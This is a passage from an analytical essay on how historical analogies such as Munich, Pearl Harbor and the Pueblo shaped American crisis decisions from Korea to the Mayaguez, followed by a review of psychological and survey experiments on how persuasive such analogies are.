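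Truman was therefore right that Moscow had made the invasion possible, but wrong to treat Kim as its instrument. The papers contain no timetable for conquering Asia. They do give some support to the lesson he drew from the 1930s, because Stalin agreed to the invasion only after he came to think the Americans would probably stay out. We cannot know whether Stalin would have tried something bigger if they had stayed out.

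Truman's belief that the invasion of South Korea was part of a wider offensive was doubtful, but it led him to act outside Korea as well. On 27 June he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait and promised more aid to the French in Indochina. China's new government, which had been preparing to invade Taiwan, regarded the fleet's arrival as an American attack on China.

### Cuba, 1962

On 15 October 1962 the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Nobody had attacked anyone, and Kennedy and his advisers knew who owned the missiles but not what they were for. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, might have wanted to protect Cuba, to gain an advantage in the dispute over Berlin, or to be able to strike the United States with little warning.

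During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials compared both Soviet conduct and a possible American air strike to Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) is the best account, and it draws on Kennedy's secret recordings of his crisis committee, the ExComm. The comparison with Soviet conduct encouraged suspicion. Tierney mentions that Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, sent a journalist to a Soviet intelligence officer, and that the journalist said events in Cuba reminded the president of Japanese deception before Pearl Harbor. Other officials said that if American aircraft bombed the missile sites without warning, the United States would be doing what Japan had done.

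Almost nobody raised this objection on the first day. The advisers wanted to destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire, and any warning would give Khrushchev time to hide them or threaten Berlin. Robert Kennedy favoured an invasion and asked whether the government could create a pretext, perhaps at the American base at Guantanamo Bay, or "sink the Maine again or something". That evening Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), mentioned Pearl Harbor, but only to warn that a surprise attack would start something larger. His superior, John McCone, drew the moral comparison the next morning, when he wrote in a memorandum that the country would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment" after a surprise attack.

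George Ball took up the point in the ExComm on 18 October, saying that a strike without warning was the kind of thing one expected from the Soviet Union. The president had been objecting to a warning, but after Ball spoke he began planning to give one. When General Maxwell Taylor suggested attacking on a Sunday, Kennedy replied that "Sunday has historic disadvantages." Robert Kennedy said that Ball had a very good point, and the next day he argued against an air strike altogether. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said that this speech had convinced him.

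Khong found no adviser in the Vietnam papers who clearly changed sides because of an analogy. Robert Kennedy comes much closer. He had been one of the most aggressive participants, but began to argue the other way after hearing the comparison in a private meeting. But his brother, the president, had changed his mind a few minutes earlier, and Robert often followed his lead. When Robert spoke for the blockade on 19 October, he was also carrying out the president's instructions to build agreement around it.

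Tierney explains how rejecting a surprise attack led Kennedy to a blockade, though it did not commit him to one. A strike with no warning could in principle have hit only the missile sites. After a warning, the Cubans would prepare their air defences, so the Americans would need a much bigger raid and would still be less certain of finding every missile. A bigger raid also made Soviet retaliation more likely. The comparison with Pearl Harbor thus ruled out the air strike with the best military case, and a strike with warning looked worse than a blockade. Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later.

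Tierney concludes that the analogy would have ruled out a surprise strike even without the other reasons against one. He finds it harder to show that the analogy was necessary, since Kennedy might have given a warning anyway to let Soviet personnel leave the sites.

The recordings don't show that the Pearl Harbor analogy was enough by itself to rule out a surprise strike, because there were always other reasons. On 18 October, just before Ball spoke, McNamara had told the president that the Americans could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which removed one of Kennedy's main objections to giving one. Four days later Kennedy told members of Congress that a surprise raid would mean making "the Pearl Harbor attack and you'd only get half" of the missiles. He may have been willing to accept the comparison for a raid that was certain to work. Commentary's *The Missiles of October*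 gives practical difficulty and morality as joint reasons for dropping the strike. By 22 October the analogy was also serving as a justification. Robert Kennedy proposed that day to tell the public that Pearl Harbor was the reason the government had never considered bombing, which would spare it from discussing the practical objections.

Without the recordings, historians would be wrong about who changed whose mind. Memoirs and early histories credit Robert Kennedy with bringing up Pearl Harbor, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, described a note in which Robert Kennedy compared himself to Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister. Nobody has found the note, and Sorensen published his account when Robert Kennedy was already beginning to think about running for president. The recordings have limits too. The United States Institute of Peace regards them as one part of a larger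 story, much of which President Kennedy himself could not see.

The analogy was also poor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told the president it was silly, because Japan had attacked without provocation a fleet thousands of miles from its own shores, whereas the Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida. Tierney largely agrees. He thinks the cases seemed alike because both involved aircraft attacking an island from the sea, and he points out that the thought of Pearl Harbor had not troubled the Kennedys when they backed an unannounced invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961. Nobody challenged the comparison in the ExComm meetings, even though it was weakening the case several people there were making.

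Tierney proposes that the effect of such a comparison depends mainly on how vivid the past event is to listeners. The men in the ExComm had been young or in mid-career in 1941, and Kennedy had fought in the Pacific. In 2003, critics who called the Iraq war a Pearl Harbor in reverse had little effect. Fewer policymakers remembered the 1941 attack, and the invasion did not look like it. Most people thought of Pearl Harbor as a sneak attack, while the critics were objecting to a preventive war that everyone could see coming.

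### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

In August 1964 there was doubt about whether one reported attack had happened at all. On 2 August, three torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* while it was collecting signals intelligence off North Vietnam. That attack is not in doubt, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). It left a single bullet hole in the ship. South Vietnamese commandos had recently raided nearby islands with American planning and training, and the North Vietnamese connected the ship with the raids.

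Washington reacted calmly. Intercepted messages showed that the boats had received confused orders, and McNamara thought that a local commander might have miscalculated or acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, but did not retaliate.

Two nights later both ships reported that they were under attack. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which Hanyok wrote as a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructs what went wrong. Late that afternoon, Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam had intercepted an order to three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for military operations. The order did not specify what kind, but the Marines took it to mean an attack on the destroyers and sent a warning. One of the three boats, *T-333*, was waiting for a tow after the Americans had damaged it on 2 August.

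Less than an hour after the captain in command, John Herrick, passed this warning to his superiors, the *Maddox* picked up its first radar contacts. Some were taken for aircraft, but no aircraft were there. Later contacts appeared for a few radar sweeps and vanished. When one seemed to turn away, officers concluded that it had fired a torpedo, and both ships began to swerve at high speed. On the *Maddox*'s sonar, the noise of these turns sounded like more torpedoes. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds and tried to avoid about two dozen reported torpedoes, though its own sonar detected none. Pilots flew to the places where the radar showed boats and saw only water. Within hours, Herrick reported that he doubted many of the radar contacts and torpedo reports.

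Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases anyway, and Congress gave him wide authority to use force in Southeast Asia. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes without the signals intelligence, because the ships' reports were so contradictory. The administration's main proof was a supposed North Vietnamese account of the battle, which the NSA had produced by combining two unrelated messages in one translation. In fact, the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging the boats it had nearly lost on 2 August and did not know exactly where the destroyers were.

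Hanyok concludes that no attack took place on 4 August and that NSA staff withheld nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts from the officials who needed them. He does not think the staff invented evidence, but says they were trying to support the Navy's claim. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, disputed parts of the study in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but found the case against a second attack convincing. They still disagreed about how the agency had handled the intelligence, and Hanyok answered Giles's objections in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

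Nobody has shown that a historical analogy shaped the reading of these signals. Hanyok attributes the mistake to errors of analysis and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The analysts did reason from a past event, but it was a clash just two days earlier with the same navy and in some cases the same boats. This was what Zelikow calls direct knowledge, and it misled them because it was so relevant. They had just watched the North Vietnamese prepare an attack, and they read the next set of messages as preparations for another.

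Johnson appealed to history after he had ordered the air strikes. In a speech at Syracuse University on the day of the strikes, he said that "aggression unchallenged is aggression unleashed", which is the lesson of Munich. The remark is good evidence of how he justified the strikes, but not of why he believed the reports.

### Tonkin as a reason for doubt

Tonkin later became a source case itself. People who invoke it argue that the public should ask for proof when a government reports an attack, because a government once went to war over one that had not happened. Hanyok published his study of Tonkin in a classified journal in 2001, and a researcher, Matthew Aid, asked for it in 2004. Senior NSA officials tried to block its release before the agency eventually released it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. *The New York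 Times* reported that they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq.

Critics of the US administration, some of whom already thought it wanted a war with Iran, revived the comparison with Tonkin after explosions damaged two tankers, the *Front Altair* and the *Kokuka Courageous*, in the Gulf of Oman on 13 June 2019. The United States blamed Iran the same day and released a video that it said showed Iranian sailors removing an unexploded mine from the hull of the *Kokuka Courageous*. Iran denied involvement. The president of the ship's owner said his crew had seen something flying towards them, which did not fit the American account of a mine.

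The comparison with the Gulf of Tonkin was a reasonable argument for publishing evidence, but a weak guide to what had happened in the Gulf of Oman. In 1964 the question was whether there had been any attack, while in 2019 two ships had been damaged and the question was who had done it. A false report in the first case is very little evidence about who caused real explosions in the second. Anyone who concluded that Iran was not responsible because governments had lied about attacks before was settling attribution by analogy, as Truman had, but in the suspect's favour. Nothing published since has shown that the American accusation was false.

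The comparison also may not have restrained anyone in power. A week later, Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump approved air strikes but then called them off. He said he stopped them because of the number of Iranians who would have died, and he did not mention Tonkin.

### The Mayaguez, 1975

Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* on 12 May 1975, near an island that both Cambodia and Vietnam claimed. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had won the Cambodian civil war, had held the capital for less than four weeks. Saigon had fallen to the North Vietnamese on 30 April, and the Americans had left both countries in defeat.

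The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) show that President Ford's advisers knew little when they met, about eight hours after the seizure of the Mayaguez. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said he had no hard information about the motive. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, apparently suggested that it might be a bureaucratic misjudgement or a by-product of Cambodian moves against the Vietnamese. His deputy, William Clements, thought the two communist governments might be quarrelling over oil. The advisers also heard that Cambodia had recently seized and released a Panamanian ship and a Philippine ship.

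Ford found the theory about oil interesting but said it did not solve the problem. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, said that even if the communists were quarrelling, they could not use the Americans in their quarrel. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller then interpreted the seizure differently, saying that it would be seen as "a test case", that people in South Korea would judge it, and that he remembered the *Pueblo*.

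North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968 and took it to the port of Wonsan. It held the crew for eleven months, until the United States signed an apology that it disowned at the same time. Johnson had sent warships to the area but used no force. Rockefeller wanted a violent response this time, and warned that if the Cambodians got hostages the affair could go on forever. Schlesinger seems to have made the second comparison, saying that the *Pueblo* had been hard to get back once it reached Wonsan. Kissinger replied that some things might have been possible in Korea, but that nobody could say what this new group would do.

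The advisers could expect a long captivity and a humiliating negotiation if they reasoned from the *Pueblo*, but a short captivity if they reasoned from the two ships that Cambodia had just released. The Cambodian cases were much closer in place and time, and they involved the same captors. Colby seems to have proposed mentioning the earlier releases in public to give the Cambodians a way out, and a colleague answered that they could find their own.

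There is good reason to doubt that the *Pueblo* made Ford's government want to act. The Daily Herald, citing the declassified minutes, reports that Kissinger first responded to the news by swearing that the United States would not sit and do nothing while its ship went into harbour. Newsday's *Declassified papers detail response to Mayaguez seizure* finds that senior officials were chiefly worried about American standing after Vietnam. Ford also had more freedom to use force than Johnson. In 1968 American forces were fighting in Vietnam and could not risk a second war. President Nixon did not retaliate when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969 for much the same reason. That constraint was gone by May 1975, and Ford might have used force even without the *Pueblo* as a precedent.

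The comparison probably had more influence on how Ford used force. If the danger was another Wonsan, the port where North Korea had taken the Pueblo's crew, the Americans had to keep the Mayaguez's crew away from the mainland. On 13 May, Ford ordered aircraft to stop boats moving between the mainland and Koh Tang, the island where the Mayaguez was anchored (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Presidential Directives*). American pilots sank several Cambodian boats the next day. They used gunfire and tear gas to try to turn back the fishing boat carrying the crew, but did not sink it because one pilot thought he had seen Caucasians on deck.

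Marines landed on Koh Tang on the morning of 15 May, Cambodian time, to free a crew that was no longer there. The Cambodians announced at about the same time that they would release the ship, so the landing cannot have caused their decision, though the earlier air attacks may have. They let the crew go that morning. According to the Clements Center's *Four Days in May*, the destroyer *Wilson* picked the men up and returned them to the *Mayaguez*, while the Marines fought on the island for the rest of the day. All 39 crew members survived. HistoryNet counts 41 American dead, 23 of them in a helicopter crash during the operation. Three Marines were left behind on Koh Tang. Christopher Lamb, who wrote a history of the crisis, said the Cambodians were believed to have executed them, according to the U.S. Department of War.

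Khmer Rouge leaders later said that a local commander had seized the ship without orders from the capital. They had an interest in saying so, but their account is close to the misjudgement Schlesinger had suggested as an explanation in the first meeting. Hughes (2016) notes that most people regarded the operation as a success at the time, but judges that it nearly ended in disaster. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, faults Ford's advisers for using historical analogy poorly. The criticism is fair on the question of intent, where the advisers passed over better evidence, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the deaths. Lamb blames the deaths on false assumptions about the operation that a few direct questions to the commanders would have exposed.

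### What the cases have in common

Truman and Rockefeller each used an analogy to infer an enemy's purpose, and each treated the event as a test of American resolve before there was much evidence about why it had happened. Later evidence supported Truman more than Rockefeller, because Truman had guessed correctly that Moscow was involved. People who use an analogy to judge intent too soon can still turn out to be partly right, but they can't know that at the time.

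The Pearl Harbor comparison worked differently in the ExComm because Ball used it to judge what his own government was about to do, not to explain Khrushchev's actions. It slowed the decision without requiring anyone to know why the missiles were in Cuba. A comparison may be more likely to restrain leaders when it likens their own side, rather than the enemy, to the villain. But the Cuban missile crisis is only one example, and MacArthur's critics in 1950 had no such comparison available.

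Officials badly misread events at Tonkin without relying on analogies to Munich or Pearl Harbor. This may be because they were unsure whether an attack was happening. Analysts use radar and intercepts to determine whether torpedo boats are approaching, and turn to history, if at all, to judge what the enemy wants. But analogies can also be used to address physical questions, as when Alger compared the *Maine* with the *Cincinnati* to argue about the cause of the *Maine*'s explosion.

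These cases show that analogies do not always push leaders towards force, that hasty analogies are not always wrong, and that a government can imagine an attack without an analogy. The cases cannot show how often analogies do harm, because they are not a random sample and crises usually become famous because they went badly.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that governments face 100 ambiguous attacks, that officials draw historical analogies in 80 of them, and that one in ten ends in disaster whether or not anybody draws an analogy. Eight of the ten disasters then involve analogies, and a historian who studies only the disasters may well conclude that analogies are dangerous. But officials also draw analogies in 72 of the 90 cases that end well, which is the same 80 per cent. To learn whether analogies are dangerous, the historian would also need the 90 cases that nobody writes about, so that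 he could compare how often things go wrong with analogies and without them.

Some of the missing cases are related to the famous ones. American officials thought the real attack of 2 August 1964 might have been a mistake and did not retaliate. The Panamanian and Philippine ships were released in 1975 without a rescue. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of the computer intrusions known as Solar Sunrise, but they did not order a strike, and the intruders turned out to be teenagers. Historians have studied these decisions far less closely than those on Vietnam, and they cannot say how many of the officials involved were thinking of earlier events.

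Choosing successful cases also distorts the picture. May, Khong and Richard Neustadt, who wrote checklists with May for officials who use history, all treat the Cuban crisis as an example of using the past well. Tierney objects that they judge the argument by the policy it supported. He thinks Kennedy chose wisely, but partly because of a superficial comparison that nobody had examined. The result also owed a good deal to chance. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to describe the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe.

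Uneven records are another source of bias. President Kennedy recorded his advisers and Truman did not, so historians can hear Robert Kennedy change his position in 1962 but must rely on Truman's own account of what he thought about on the flight from Kansas City. The Pearl Harbor analogy may look more influential than the others partly because the 1962 discussions were recorded.

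## What experiments show about analogies and judgment

Experimenters can test on a small scale how an analogy affects judgment by reminding only some participants, chosen at random, of a past event. Historians cannot make this comparison because they cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis without the memory of Pearl Harbor. They also have to study officials who chose their own comparisons and sometimes adjusted the history to suit them, a problem that random assignment removes. E-International Relations describes American supporters of intervention who rewrote the Vietnam War as winnable to support the lessons they were promoting.

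Most participants have been students or members of the public, who read a page or two about a crisis and answered questions alone.

### Irrelevant reminders of two wars

In the third study of *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science undergraduates how they would resolve an invented international crisis. He included details that resembled earlier events but had no bearing on the right policy, and these details influenced the students' recommendations.

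According to later accounts of the experiment, students read about a dictatorship threatening a small democratic neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and a briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, they fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version, which evoked the Second World War, favoured a more forceful response. But both groups gave similar ratings of how closely the crisis resembled each war, so they had apparently not noticed what was influencing them.

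The archival research on Vietnam and Cuba depends on somebody having named the analogy. But if a detail like the boxcars can change someone's advice without his noticing, an analogy may change an official's judgement without leaving a record in the files. Process tracing would then miss some of history's influence, while still counting remarks that had none.

One experiment with 42 students is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. At most about 20 people read each version, so a few unusually warlike students could have shifted the result. Gilovich found the same pattern in two studies of professionals, though on a very different subject. The 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave higher ratings to invented players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional player in the same position.

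### Who is George Bush?

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. President George H. W. Bush had compared Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler. During the first two days of the war, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 psychology students in Los Angeles to accept that comparison for the sake of argument, then name the closest match in the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992).

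Many of them knew too little about the war to do this. A third offered no match for Bush, the United States or both, and the researchers could use only 42 students' answers in their main analysis. Of these students, 81 per cent gave a consistent set of roles, with 21 matching Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s, and 13 matching Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The other eight separated the leader from his country, for instance by matching Bush with Churchill and the United States with the United States of the 1940s.

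The match students chose for one country also affected their matches for the others. Of the students who had cast the United States as Britain, none used Britain for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France. Of those who had not already used Britain, half of the students who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain.

A few weeks later Spellman and Holyoak tried to disrupt this consistency. They gave 76 other students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases. Two of the histories combined the leader of one country with the war effort of another, such as Churchill's leadership and American supplies. Among students whose answers the researchers could classify, 86 per cent of those who read these two histories still kept leader and country together, compared with 89 per cent of those who read the other two. The emphasis did affect which pair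 the students chose. They mostly chose the pair whose leader their history had featured.

The researchers explain these results with a computer model of how people match two situations. The program starts with many possible matches, such as Iraq with Germany, Kuwait with Poland and Kuwait with Austria. Matches that belong together strengthen each other. If "Iraq attacked Kuwait" corresponds to "Germany attacked Poland", then Iraq should correspond to Germany and Kuwait to Poland. Matches that compete for the same role weaken each other, so support for Poland counts against Austria. The program also favours matches between relations with similar meanings, and any match the user fixes in advance, here Saddam with Hitler. It adjusts all the strengths together repeatedly until they stop changing. For each of the four histories, its answers were the most common or second most common among the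 students. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers translated the histories into the program's notation by hand and had to guess what the students already knew.

From the single comparison of Saddam to Hitler, the students worked out for themselves that the United States was the defender and Saudi Arabia the next likely victim. Spellman and Holyoak think this is why the comparison helped Bush. Most Americans knew little about Kuwait before August 1990 and had heard facts that supported different conclusions. Kuwait had oil but was not a democracy, and Washington had supported Saddam in his earlier war with Iran. The analogy with the Second World War gave each country a role, and those roles implied that the United States, as the defender, should fight.

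Comparing Bush to Churchill or to Roosevelt, the two popular choices, could suggest different policies, though the researchers did not test this. Britain declared war in 1939 after Germany invaded Poland, while the United States stayed out until Japan attacked it in 1941. The Churchill comparison therefore offers a precedent for going to war over Kuwait, and the Roosevelt comparison offers one for supplying weapons first. Someone who sees Bush as Roosevelt may not notice this difference, because both men are remembered as heroes of the Second World War.

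The study does not show that the comparison led anyone to support the war, because the students had to accept the comparison whether or not they thought it fair. The researchers suggest, with little qualification, that the United States went to war because of an analogy. They base this claim on press reports of how Western leaders made their decisions, and their experiments don't test it.

### Why some events come to mind first

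Gilovich put reminders of past cases in his materials, while Spellman and Holyoak told participants which cases to compare. They were studying different steps in reasoning by analogy, in which a person recalls a past case, matches its parts to those of the present event, draws a conclusion, and checks that conclusion against what they know.

People rely on different kinds of similarity when they recall a past case and when they match it to the present one. Surface similarity is a likeness in details that stand out, such as boxcars or a leader's moustache. Structural similarity is a likeness in how the parts of an event affect each other. Hitler's early gains encouraged him to demand more. If taking Kuwait would have encouraged Saddam in the same way, the two cases share a causal structure. In earlier experiments that Spellman and Holyoak review, surface details largely determined which case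 people recalled. Once people have a case in mind, they pay more attention to causes and can set aside superficial differences. But causes also help people recall cases, and surface details also affect the matching.

A person can therefore reason carefully from a badly chosen case. An adviser may compare a crisis with Munich point by point and reach a sensible conclusion about the comparison, without asking why he thought of Munich rather than a less dramatic dispute that ended in compromise. Ernest May complained that policymakers take the first analogy that occurs to them, and experiments on memory suggest why that analogy is often unsuitable.

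Besides events that resemble the new one on the surface, people easily recall events that were dramatic, that they lived through, or that they have heard about many times. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a new event occurs, an official who remembers Pearl Harbor vividly may think of it before better comparisons, and may also overestimate how often surprise attacks happen. Quickly repaired equipment failures are far more common, but almost nobody remembers them.

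The evidence on personal experience is mixed. In a Chilean survey experiment by Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger (2023), which compared police violence with Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, people who had lived under Pinochet reacted more strongly. Later American surveys found no such difference for the Cuban missile crisis or the Bosnian War. The results may differ because the president in the American surveys told everyone about the past event, so respondents did not have to recall it. Age could still affect which events officials think of unprompted, even if it does not affect how they respond to one that a speaker supplies.

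### Three surveys about a president's analogies

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran the largest set of experiments on analogies in foreign policy, reported in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024). They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 4,444 American adults in three rounds, in April 2023, May 2024 and June 2024. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the research in August 2026 as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*. The results below come from the December 2024 manuscript.

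Each respondent read about a crisis in 2030 and the decision of a fictional president, Stephen Richards. Everyone who read about a given crisis saw the same policy, but only some saw Richards compare the crisis with a past event. All respondents then rated on a five-point scale whether he had chosen the best strategy. The table shows how much the comparison raised the average rating, after adjusting for respondents' party, age, attitude to military force and other characteristics.

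| Crisis | President's decision | Past event | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China prepares to seize Taiwan (2023) | Send American forces to stop it | Munich | 0.21 |
| China builds a base with nuclear missiles in Panama | Blockade the base | Cuban missile crisis | 0.17 |
| Myanmar's government kills Rohingya civilians | Bomb its forces | Bosnian War | 0.30 |
| Iran is close to a nuclear bomb | Strike its nuclear sites without changing the regime | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | 0.02 |
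| China prepares to seize Taiwan (2024) | Send American forces to stop it | Munich | 0.34 |

Across the three surveys, the comparisons raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, a moderate effect. If 50 people in 100 thought so without the comparison, about 57 would think so with it.

The comparisons made no detectable difference in the Iran scenario. Blair and colleagues suggest that this is because the president used Vietnam or the Philippines to argue against overthrowing the Iranian government, whereas respondents rated a decision to launch a limited air strike. An argument against overthrowing the government wouldn't necessarily make an air strike more attractive. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and the Iran scenario also differed from the others in its country, type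 of threat and source cases.

The researchers expected familiar events to be more persuasive than obscure ones, but ratings of the president's strategy did not differ reliably between the Vietnam analogy and the analogy to the Philippine–American War of 1899–1902. More than half of the respondents in the second survey knew nothing about the Philippine–American War, while fewer than 7 per cent said the same of Vietnam. The Vietnam analogy did make people somewhat more confident that the policy would succeed. The researchers also expected failures to persuade better than successes. They had the president describe Bosnia either as an intervention that saved lives or as one that came too late, and found no advantage for the second description.

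The effect was also similar for hawks and doves, and for people with more and less general knowledge of foreign affairs. Republicans responded less than others to the Bosnian comparison, but many of them already favoured intervention in Myanmar.

The comparisons also raised the share of people who saw the president as intelligent, competent and knowledgeable about history by 14.2 points, more than they raised expectations of success (7.8 points) or the belief that the benefits would outweigh the costs (5.8 points). Some of this is unsurprising, since a president who explains the Munich agreement shows that he knows some history. But it suggests that an analogy can persuade in two ways. The listener may use the past event to predict what will happen in the new one, as Khong's AE framework describes, or may conclude that the speaker knows what he is talking about.

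The result also depends a good deal on what the other group read. In the first survey, the president who made no comparison said that the country had never faced such a threat. The president who cited Munich or Cuba gave a paragraph of history with a clear moral. So only the second president gave a reason for his policy, and the first had also admitted that he had nothing to guide him. Part of the gain may have come from that contrast and not from the history.

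The third survey deals with this problem better. Some respondents read that Richards would defend Taiwan because his "gut and intuition" told him that China would go on to take more territory. Others read that experts from the Defense and State Departments, who had studied China for decades, had reached the same conclusion. The Munich comparison scored 0.17 points higher than the gut feeling on the question about strategy. Compared with the gut feeling, it also made the president look better, but it did not make people more confident that the policy would succeed.

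The Munich comparison had no clear advantage over the experts. The estimate favoured it by 0.08 points, but the margin of error ran from slightly worse than the experts to about a quarter of a point better. This is a striking result for anyone worried about the misuse of history, because respondents found the president's decision about equally convincing whether it was backed by experts who had supposedly studied China for decades or by a comparison to a 1938 conference in which China took no part.

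### Experiments with weaker results

Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier evidence pointed to weak effects or none. They cite Barnes and Hicks (2022), who tested the claim that a government must balance its budget as a household does, and Blumenau and Lauderdale (2024), who compared how persuasive different kinds of political argument are and found appeals to authority among the most effective.

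The findings probably differ partly because the topics do. Voters hear about public spending all the time, and many already share their party's view of it, but few Americans have a settled opinion about what to do if China builds a missile base in Panama. In the Chilean study, too, the comparison with Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined towards it, such as those on the left. The household budget analogy is also not historical, so it cannot make a politician look well informed about the past.

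The comparison condition is at least as important. Almost any reason will seem better than none, but an analogy compared with other arguments has to add something they lack. In the 2024 Taiwan survey, a president who cited Munich did well against one who gave no justification, but no better than one who cited experts. On this reading, the studies are largely consistent, and a leader who cites history gains mainly from having a respectable argument.

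Topic cannot explain everything, because some experiments on foreign policy have also found little effect. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spoke of Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001 to Americans, and of the Holocaust to Israelis. The excerpts produced the expected emotions in every country studied, but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little. By contrast, the first survey by Blair and colleagues found better ratings for the policy but no reliable effect on emotion. Zelensky was a foreign leader asking for help in a real war that his listeners had been following, whereas the fictional president in that survey was announcing a decision in a crisis that nobody had heard of before.

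Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, measured what people expected to happen, which is closer to judgement. In their first study, 132 students, most of them Belgian, read one of two explanations for the Second World War, either the harsh treaty the victors imposed on Germany at Versailles in 1919 or the concessions made at Munich. In what they believed was a separate study, the students then read an invented newspaper article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for civilian or for military purposes.

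Nobody mentioned Germany in connection with Iran, so the students had to make the link themselves. If they did, reading about Versailles should have made them more pessimistic about an uncompromising policy, and reading about Munich should have made them more pessimistic about a conciliatory one. On a scale from −100 to 100, expectations were about 12 points lower on average when the American policy matched the mistake in the lesson. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 392 people in Britain, the averages for matching and non-matching policies were almost identical.

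Two more studies used other lessons and other events, the campaign against the Islamic State and the Catalan independence referendum. Across all four studies combined, the lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Among people who knew less than most about the current event, it shifted them by 0.24, which is still a small effect. Ghilani and colleagues first noticed this difference while exploring the data from the Belgian students, and then predicted it for the later studies.

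Their results cast doubt on whether people generally apply a lesson to a new event without prompting. Gilovich's students apparently did, but he had put the reminders inside the description of the crisis, whereas the Belgian and British participants had to apply a lesson from one text to another. Citizens may need a politician to tell them that Iran is like Germany before the comparison has much effect. Even then, they may agree that a president chose well without changing their forecast of what the other side will do.

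### Support for a policy and blame for an event

In all of these experiments on international crises, the participants knew which governments they were judging. China was preparing to invade, Myanmar's government was killing civilians, and Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait. The participants rated a decision, predicted an outcome or matched countries with roles, but they did not have to work out who had caused an event or whether it was intentional. The results therefore show directly how people respond to a known adversary, but are only indirect evidence about attribution.

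The study of Saddam and Bush suggests how an analogy might affect attribution. The students in Los Angeles liked to fill every role in an analogy consistently. If a power grid fails for unknown reasons and a minister calls it another Pearl Harbor, people who accept the comparison and reason as the students did would need to identify an attacker to match Japan, and the obvious candidate is whichever rival they already distrust. If the minister compared the failure to Chernobyl, which had no attacker, the same people could blame a negligent manager on the same facts.

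That is an extrapolation, because the students were matching countries that everyone knew to be involved in the Gulf crisis, and they could write "none" when they saw no match. A direct test would give several groups the same report of an unexplained failure in a computer network or an AI system. One group would also read a comparison with Pearl Harbor, another would read a comparison with Chernobyl, and a third would read no comparison. The researchers would ask each person who was probably responsible, whether the harm was deliberate, and how confident they were. Without the third group, the researchers could not tell whether the Pearl Harbor comparison had increased suspicion of a rival or the Chernobyl comparison had reduced it.

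### From students and voters to officials

Analogies could influence officials either less or more than they influence survey respondents. Officials have intelligence reports and staff, and colleagues who want a different policy will attack their comparisons, as George Ball and McGeorge Bundy attacked each other's in 1965. A respondent reads one comparison with nobody to contradict it. But officials also seem to reason from past cases a great deal. Blair and colleagues cite 1994 research by Sylvan, Ostrom and Gannon, who found the habit particularly common among foreign policy experts appointed to the American national security bureaucracy.

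Kertzer (2022) found that the gaps between elites and the public are smaller than scholars commonly assume, and that experimental effects on ordinary people tended to appear in elite samples too. Blair and colleagues therefore expect officials to respond to analogies much as their respondents did, but they have not tested this and recommend that someone do so. Gilovich's coaches were experts at judging football players, and an irrelevant comparison still affected their ratings. But a coach has less reason to be careful when rating an invented player than when choosing a real one.

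Ghilani and colleagues found in their work on Iran that the lessons of history had the most effect on people who knew little about the current event. If they are right, knowledge should protect officials from the influence of analogies. The American surveys seem to contradict this, since better-informed respondents were just as easy to persuade, but the two teams measured different kinds of knowledge. Ghilani and colleagues asked how much people knew about the particular situation they were judging, while the American quiz tested general knowledge, such as who led al-Qaeda and which president ended the Bretton Woods monetary system.

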